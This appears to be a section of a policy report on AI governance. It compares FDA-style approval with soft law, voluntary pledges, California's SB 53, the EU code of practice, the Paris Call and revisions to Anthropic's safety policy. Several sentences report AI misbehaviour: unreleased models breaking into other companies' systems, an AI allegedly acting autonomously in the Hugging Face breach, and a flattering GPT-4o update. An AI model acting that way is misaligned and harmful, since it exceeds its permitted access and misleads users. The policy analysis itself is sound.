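The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily give it confidential files about their models. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026) compares this to how a gel capsule manufacturer can tell the agency what is in its capsules without telling every drug company that uses them. As Applied Clinical Trials (2026) points out, filing them wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, and a device maker using the model would still have to prove its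 own product safe and effective. The arrangement would help only if developers took part, and a company that earns little from medicine may not.

The agency received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and they take differing positions. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, supports the two-part sorting but warns that a badly judged framework could delay useful products and discourage investment.

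### Whether the model transfers to general-purpose AI

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto. The law requires a company to run tests, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. Because it needs approval, the company tests more than it otherwise would, and in the way the regulator wants. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, so they have reason to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge the next one. AI companies depend on new models too, so they might well have the same incentive. Fines are a weaker incentive because, as AI Now observes, large technology companies can treat them as an ordinary business expense.

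The FDA's testing is harder to apply to AI, because a general-purpose model has no equivalent of the named disease that a drug is meant to treat. AI Now therefore thinks the FDA's approach suits particular applications best, and suggests looking to financial regulation for the underlying models. A drug's purpose isn't fully defined either, since American doctors write around a fifth of prescriptions for uses the FDA never approved. But doctors are trained and can lose their licences, and insurers can refuse to pay. AI Now calls doctors and insurers a second line of defence, which most chatbot users don't have.

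Even the product is hard to define. A company can't alter an approved molecule and sell the result as the same drug, but anyone with a model's weights can retrain it. New tools can also make an unchanged model more dangerous. A regulator could borrow the idea of a change plan and approve routine updates in advance, but the plan would bind only the developer, not other people who download the weights.

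Tests for catastrophic AI risks also have no agreed end point. Toxicologists know that many drugs damage the liver, and they know how to measure the damage. Carpenter and Ezell consider the lack of anything comparable for AI perhaps the most important obstacle to approval. Testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell point out, for example, that financial stress tests before 2008 didn't include a large enough fall in house prices.

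For some dangers, regulators could use a surrogate. They might give one group of novices a model and another group only a search engine, then compare how well each plans a difficult laboratory task. Companies have run small trials of this kind. But such a trial measures how much the model helps with one step towards a weapon, and nobody can ethically run the follow-up study that would show whether the surrogate predicts attacks. The FDA eventually found out that it was wrong about Makena, but an AI regulator might discover a similar mistake only after a disaster, or never.

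An AI model can do harm before anyone asks to sell it. A failed drug mostly sits on a shelf, as Carpenter and Ezell put it, but someone can steal an unreleased model, and in 2026 models still in testing broke into other companies' systems. Requiring approval only at release would not have prevented those break-ins. The FDA is a useful example here because its control starts before the first human trial, long before sale. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether AI developers should likewise need permission for large training runs or for running the data centres involved. Companies that rent out computing power could help a regulator detect such runs, but a developer could move to a country with weaker rules.

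A hosted AI model would be easier to recall than a drug. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, whereas a drug company has to get pills back from pharmacies and patients. Once a company publishes a model's weights, however, nobody can recall them. If governments adopt approval for AI, it would make sense to require more evidence before a company publishes a powerful model than before it offers the same model as a hosted service.

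Approval would also have to be much faster for AI than it is for drugs. The FDA usually aims to review a new drug within ten months of accepting the application, which comes after years of trials. AI models improve so quickly that many would be out of date after a ten-month review, and the delay would hurt small companies most.

### What approval makes companies find out

Defenders of approval can answer that it produces knowledge nobody would otherwise have. Disclosure laws can only make companies share what they already know, but a regulator with a veto can hold a product back until the company runs the missing study. AI Now quotes the law professor Amy Kapczynski as saying that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to investigate.

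American drug history is fairly strong evidence that markets can fail to separate effective drugs from useless ones. When Congress began to require proof of effectiveness in 1962, thousands of drugs were already on sale, and the FDA had to check whether they worked. By 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, including many that doctors had prescribed for years. Hayek's followers are right that people learn things through markets, but patients who would have recovered anyway can easily credit a useless drug.

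AI Now thinks AI policy has focused on safety and neglected whether products work. A regulator can't sensibly decide how much risk to accept from software that screens job applicants until somebody shows that it picks better employees. This is a good argument for requiring approval for particular uses of AI, where people can agree on what success means. It is weaker for a general-purpose model, which may be excellent at programming and poor at legal advice.

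Drug companies pay fees that fund much of the FDA's review work, and AI Now worries that this gives them influence over the agency. But expertise still requires funding. The FDA had a budget of $7.2 billion in 2024, while the Federal Trade Commission, which AI Now describes as the main American agency enforcing existing law against AI companies, had $430 million in 2023. A new AI agency with a veto but few experts would have to either approve models it didn't understand or delay all of them.

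Carpenter and Ezell don't think these obstacles are permanent. Drug approval took most of a century to develop, and it depended on advances in statistics and pharmacology that nobody in 1906 could have written into a law. They expect regulators to learn what a stricter system would need by starting with lighter rules, such as registration and incident reporting. They also fear that this gradual approach could fail for the most severe risks, because people might not be able to recover from a catastrophe.

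## Soft law and voluntary commitments

Governments, industry groups, charities and companies write soft law. They can agree on a text and publish it without parliamentary approval, so soft law is an obvious answer to the pacing problem. Thierer's case for restraint also relies on it. But regulators don't enforce voluntary codes, so somebody else needs a reason to insist that companies follow them.

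### What gives soft law its force

Customers can enforce voluntary standards by making compliance a condition of purchase. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, a policy researcher then at Arizona State University, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent* (2022) that soft-law standards can promote responsible buying of AI. Since 2014, for example, the British government has required suppliers on some contracts to hold a basic computer security certificate. A firm can ignore the scheme, but then it can't win those contracts.

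Certificates also let buyers who know little about a technology rely on an outside auditor. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, an auditor can certify that a company has sensible procedures for managing AI, but this is weak evidence of whether a particular model is safe.

Insurers can charge more for risky products or refuse to cover them. Tournas and Bowman (2021), in *AI Insurance*, call insurers "quasi-regulators" and use nanotechnology as a precedent. Munich Re, Swiss Re and Lloyd's of London all published early reports on nanomaterials, largely because they feared another wave of lawsuits like those over asbestos. In 2010 an insurer owned by AIG launched a special policy for nanomaterial makers, which it no longer seems to offer. Tournas and Bowman knew of no significant claims for harm to health, so the example doesn't show that the insurers' early attention made anyone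 safer. Insurance also works poorly for catastrophes, because a company has little reason to insure against damage far greater than everything it owns.

Courts can use a voluntary standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done, but they aren't bound by it. In a 1932 American case, two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned them about. No law required tugs to carry radios, and few owners supplied them, but the court still held the tug company liable. An AI company could likewise follow its industry's usual practice and still lose in court if the court found the whole industry careless.

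These pressures work best together. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators set up an institute that inspects and scores their plants. The scores affect operators' insurance premiums, and a government regulator that can close a plant backs the institute. Most AI pledges have no inspector, no link to insurance and no regulator with comparable power.

### Marchant's case

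Gary Marchant argues for soft law in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). People can try a soft-law programme, keep what works and drop the rest. A programme can apply in many countries at once and doesn't have to wait for legislators. Marchant recalls people insisting fifteen years earlier that only hard law could govern nanotechnology, but in 2021 the United States still had no law specific to it.

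Marchant doesn't think companies should simply regulate themselves. Leading journals require stem cell scientists to show that they followed agreed standards, and scientists have a strong incentive to comply because their careers depend on publishing. Companies may also follow guidelines, such as those for self-driving cars, to avoid stricter regulation later. Marchant concedes that guidelines work less well when they hurt profits, for example by asking companies not to use AI to manipulate customers.

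Scientists who follow the stem cell standards get published, but an AI company that delays a model for safety tests may just lose customers to a competitor that doesn't.

### The Arizona State survey

Marchant and Gutierrez also tried to find out how much soft law for AI existed. In Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, they describe a scoping review, a broad search meant to map a field, that found 634 programmes published between 2001 and 2019. They labelled each one using up to 107 variables and themes, such as who created it and which subjects it covered.

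About 90% of the programmes dated from 2017 or later. Public bodies created 36% of them, so governments use soft law a good deal themselves. Another 21% came from alliances of governments, companies and non-profits.

Only about 30% of the programmes, roughly 190, had a publicly stated way of enforcing or implementing their provisions. That figure overstates how many had strong enforcement, because Marchant and Gutierrez counted internal measures, such as committees and procedures, as well as checks by outsiders. Some programmes may have had unpublished mechanisms, though.

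The survey covers only what the documents say, so it can't show whether anyone complied with them, and it ends three years before ChatGPT was released. Still, the existence of 634 programmes is itself a problem, because a company can choose the least demanding one.

Marchant and Wendell Wallach had already proposed a remedy for this kind of clutter in *Coordinating Technology Governance* (2015). They called for a governance coordinating committee for each emerging technology, starting with two trials, one for AI and robotics and one for synthetic biology. The committee would bring together government, industry, researchers and the public. It would coordinate their work without taking it over, by tracking what everyone was doing, comparing programmes, warning of new problems and looking for gaps.

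A committee like this could catch harms that no single regulator covers, and it would need no new legal powers. But it would then have to rely on persuasion. Marchant and Wallach also acknowledged that it wasn't obvious who should fund it, choose its members or hold it to account. No government seems to have set one up for AI in the form they proposed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, does a small part of the job by sharing information among leading developers, but it isn't independent of them because they are its members.

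### Scoring the companies

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models for dangers and protecting model weights from theft. Nine more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described.

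*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines companies' promises rather than their conduct. A safety framework is a company's published policy on catastrophic risks. It usually lists the dangerous abilities the company will test for and the safeguards needed if a model has them. Companies agreed to publish such frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Stelling and colleagues, working at the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve of them against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

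| | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 | 12 |
| Criteria | 30, each scored yes or no | 65, each scored from 0 to 100% and weighted |
| Typical score | 53% (mean) | 18% (median) |
| Highest | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 34% |
| Lowest | Apple, 13% | Cohere, 8% |

The two sets of scores aren't comparable. Wang and colleagues gave credit for modest steps, while Stelling and colleagues deliberately used a standard that no AI company has yet met. By that standard, a company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored only 54%.

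Scores on individual commitments are more informative than the totals. All 16 companies in the White House study reported what their models could do, which also promotes their products. Eleven of them scored zero for protecting model weights, and the average on that commitment was about 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but that can't be right, because the other five companies each earned at most two thirds of the points, which would make the average at most 21%.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government.

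This pattern fits Marchant's worry about profits, but it doesn't prove that companies broke their promises. Most of the commitments didn't require them to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Some high scores also mean little. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-made images and sound, partly because half of them made no models that produce either and got the points automatically. Nobody knows what the companies would have done without the commitments.

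The frameworks were weakest on dangers nobody has thought of yet. No company described a proper process for finding new kinds of risk, and all scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Many reserved the right to decide later, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". This flexibility makes sense when the science is unsettled, but it leaves outsiders little to check. But ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for describing how they decide whether to develop or release a model.

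Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped one of the twelve, G42, write its framework, which came third. They also note that rankings depend on what one measures. In their study, Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but another group that looked at safety work more broadly gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

### From pledge to legal duty

Soft law sometimes turns into hard law, and safety frameworks are the clearest case in AI. Anthropic published the first prominent one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed. The Seoul commitments of 2024 spread the practice, although six signatories, including Mistral, had not published a framework when Stelling and colleagues did their study.

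In September 2025 California adopted Senate Bill 53, which took effect the following January. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. If a company makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version within 30 days and explain why. Legislators didn't have to invent the idea, because companies had already tried out frameworks for more than two years.

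California mostly lets each company write the rules it must then follow, so a company that makes precise promises is easier to fine than one that makes vague ones. Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what would count as a violation. They also note that Anthropic published a compliance framework in December 2025, separate from its older voluntary policy. They scored the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive than the compliance framework.

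Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the plaintiffs suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach have already cited the law to argue that OpenAI can't escape liability by saying its AI acted autonomously.

Voluntary pledges don't always lead to laws, however. The 2023 White House commitments were supposed to last until regulation on the same subjects came into force. Three years later, Congress still hadn't passed any, and on 29 September 2026 the White House announced another voluntary agreement. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the signers included representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised robust internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors'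 reports.

President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The accord does address real gaps, such as internal audit, for which Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI had all scored zero in the framework study. Its text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time", without giving a date.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is partly soft law and partly hard law. The AI Act imposes duties, such as reducing systemic risk, but gives little detail on how to meet them. Independent experts therefore wrote the code after consulting around a thousand participants, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

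Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the AI Act, and must send the AI Office a safety framework that meets the code's criteria. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show compliance in some other way. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but the Act still applies to both.

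This arrangement answers two common complaints. Officials and experts can update the code without a new law, and the Commission can fine a company that neglects the legal duties behind it. The arrangement also sets a minimum for what a framework must contain, which California largely doesn't. Its weakness is that companies help write the document the regulator will judge them by. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained in 2025 that model developers had better access to the drafters than other participants did.

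### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups signed that day. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) has three parts. The signers want a common way to evaluate advanced models and agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They accept responsibility according to their role, and governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers. They also commit to sharing information about serious incidents.

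The firmest promise is that developers will build ways to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". This covers the period before release, when lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies. Other promises are much looser. Developers will support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", a commitment qualified again in the same sentence by "as appropriate". The signers agree to explore whether a cooperation mechanism for incidents would help. They also promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but this has little effect in countries without such standards.

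The Paris Call sets no deadlines, penalties or shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Seven weeks earlier, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The Paris text mentions that appeal approvingly but doesn't adopt its main demand.

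The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign, although the American treasury secretary took part in the discussion. A shared standard is of limited use if some of the strongest developers stay outside it. Google and Meta had signed the White House accord six weeks earlier, so they don't object to pledges in general.

By the next day, the Dutch government had added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone to its list, bringing the number of governments to nine. The number of companies had fallen to nine because Sakana AI of Japan was no longer on the list, with no explanation. "Verification" was now among the urgent priorities. A treaty couldn't be changed overnight like that, but its readers would know who had agreed to what.

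On 4 December, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft had signed ten "Dumfries House Principles", which grew out of a meeting with King Charles. These principles are the third set of promises that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed in about ten weeks.

### Whether soft law changes faster

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety framework, has been public long enough to test the claim that soft law adapts faster.

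| Version | Date | A notable change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Reorganised the tests and the safeguards they trigger |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Added a threshold for help with weapons and split the one for AI research |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excluded some insiders from the threats its security standard had to stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Dropped an unconditional promise to hold back dangerous models |

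Marchant is right about the speed of this framework. It was revised four times in 29 months, or about once every seven months, while the EU amended the AI Act once in the two years after it entered into force.

The direction of the changes is less reassuring. Version 2.2 came eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that security standard. Until version 3.0, the company had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It dropped the unconditional form of that promise partly because pausing alone, while less careful competitors carried on, might make the world less safe. This may well be true, but it means the promise lasted only until competition made it hard to keep.

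Technical standards are also soft law, but they are slow to produce. Europe's standards bodies took 3 years and 5 months after the Commission's request to publish the first one for high-risk AI, slightly longer than the AI Act took from proposal to entry into force. A company can revise its own policy whenever its leaders agree, but a standards committee has to reconcile many companies and countries, much as a legislature does.

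### Objections and replies

Competition can weaken voluntary commitments across an industry. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure the risk of a new model relative to what competitors have already released. If each new release were allowed 10% more risk than the riskiest model already on the market, then after ten releases the accepted risk would be about 2.6 times the original level (1.1^10), even though each increase was small.

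Older industries also give reason to doubt voluntary commitments. After the 1984 disaster in Bhopal, India, chemical companies started a programme called Responsible Care. In a 2000 study, the management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox looked at American members in years when the programme had no real sanctions, and found that they were reducing pollution more slowly than non-members. Dirty companies may have joined to improve their image, and AI pledges could attract companies for the same reason.

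A company that writes its own rules can leave out whatever would be inconvenient without having to capture a regulator, as xAI did when it removed specific danger thresholds that had appeared in the draft of its framework. Critics also object that unelected people write most soft law. A president and a few executives signed the White House accord, and Congress did not vote on it. According to Brookings, most of the programmes in the Arizona State survey came from richer countries but also affect people elsewhere.

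Defenders of soft law can reply that the realistic alternative is often no rule at all. Duball reports that Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said technological change had made the solutions in an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete and that consensus was elusive. Soft law can also survive a change of government. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, but the companies' 2023 commitments remained. A voluntary code can also improve democratic debate if legislators see what works before they vote. The danger is that they will decide a signed pledge makes legislation unnecessary.

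Hard law is often loosened and ignored too. The EU postponed its high-risk rules just before they were due to apply, which is similar to what Anthropic did in May 2025, although Parliament debated and voted on the change in public. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish bias audits of hiring software. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. Some of the others may not have used software that the law covers, but employers decide that for themselves, so it was hard to tell which of them were breaking the law.

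So a statute that nobody enforces may achieve no more than a pledge. But New York can send inspectors to those employers whenever it chooses, while American officials have no penalty to impose under the September accord if they think a company has broken it.
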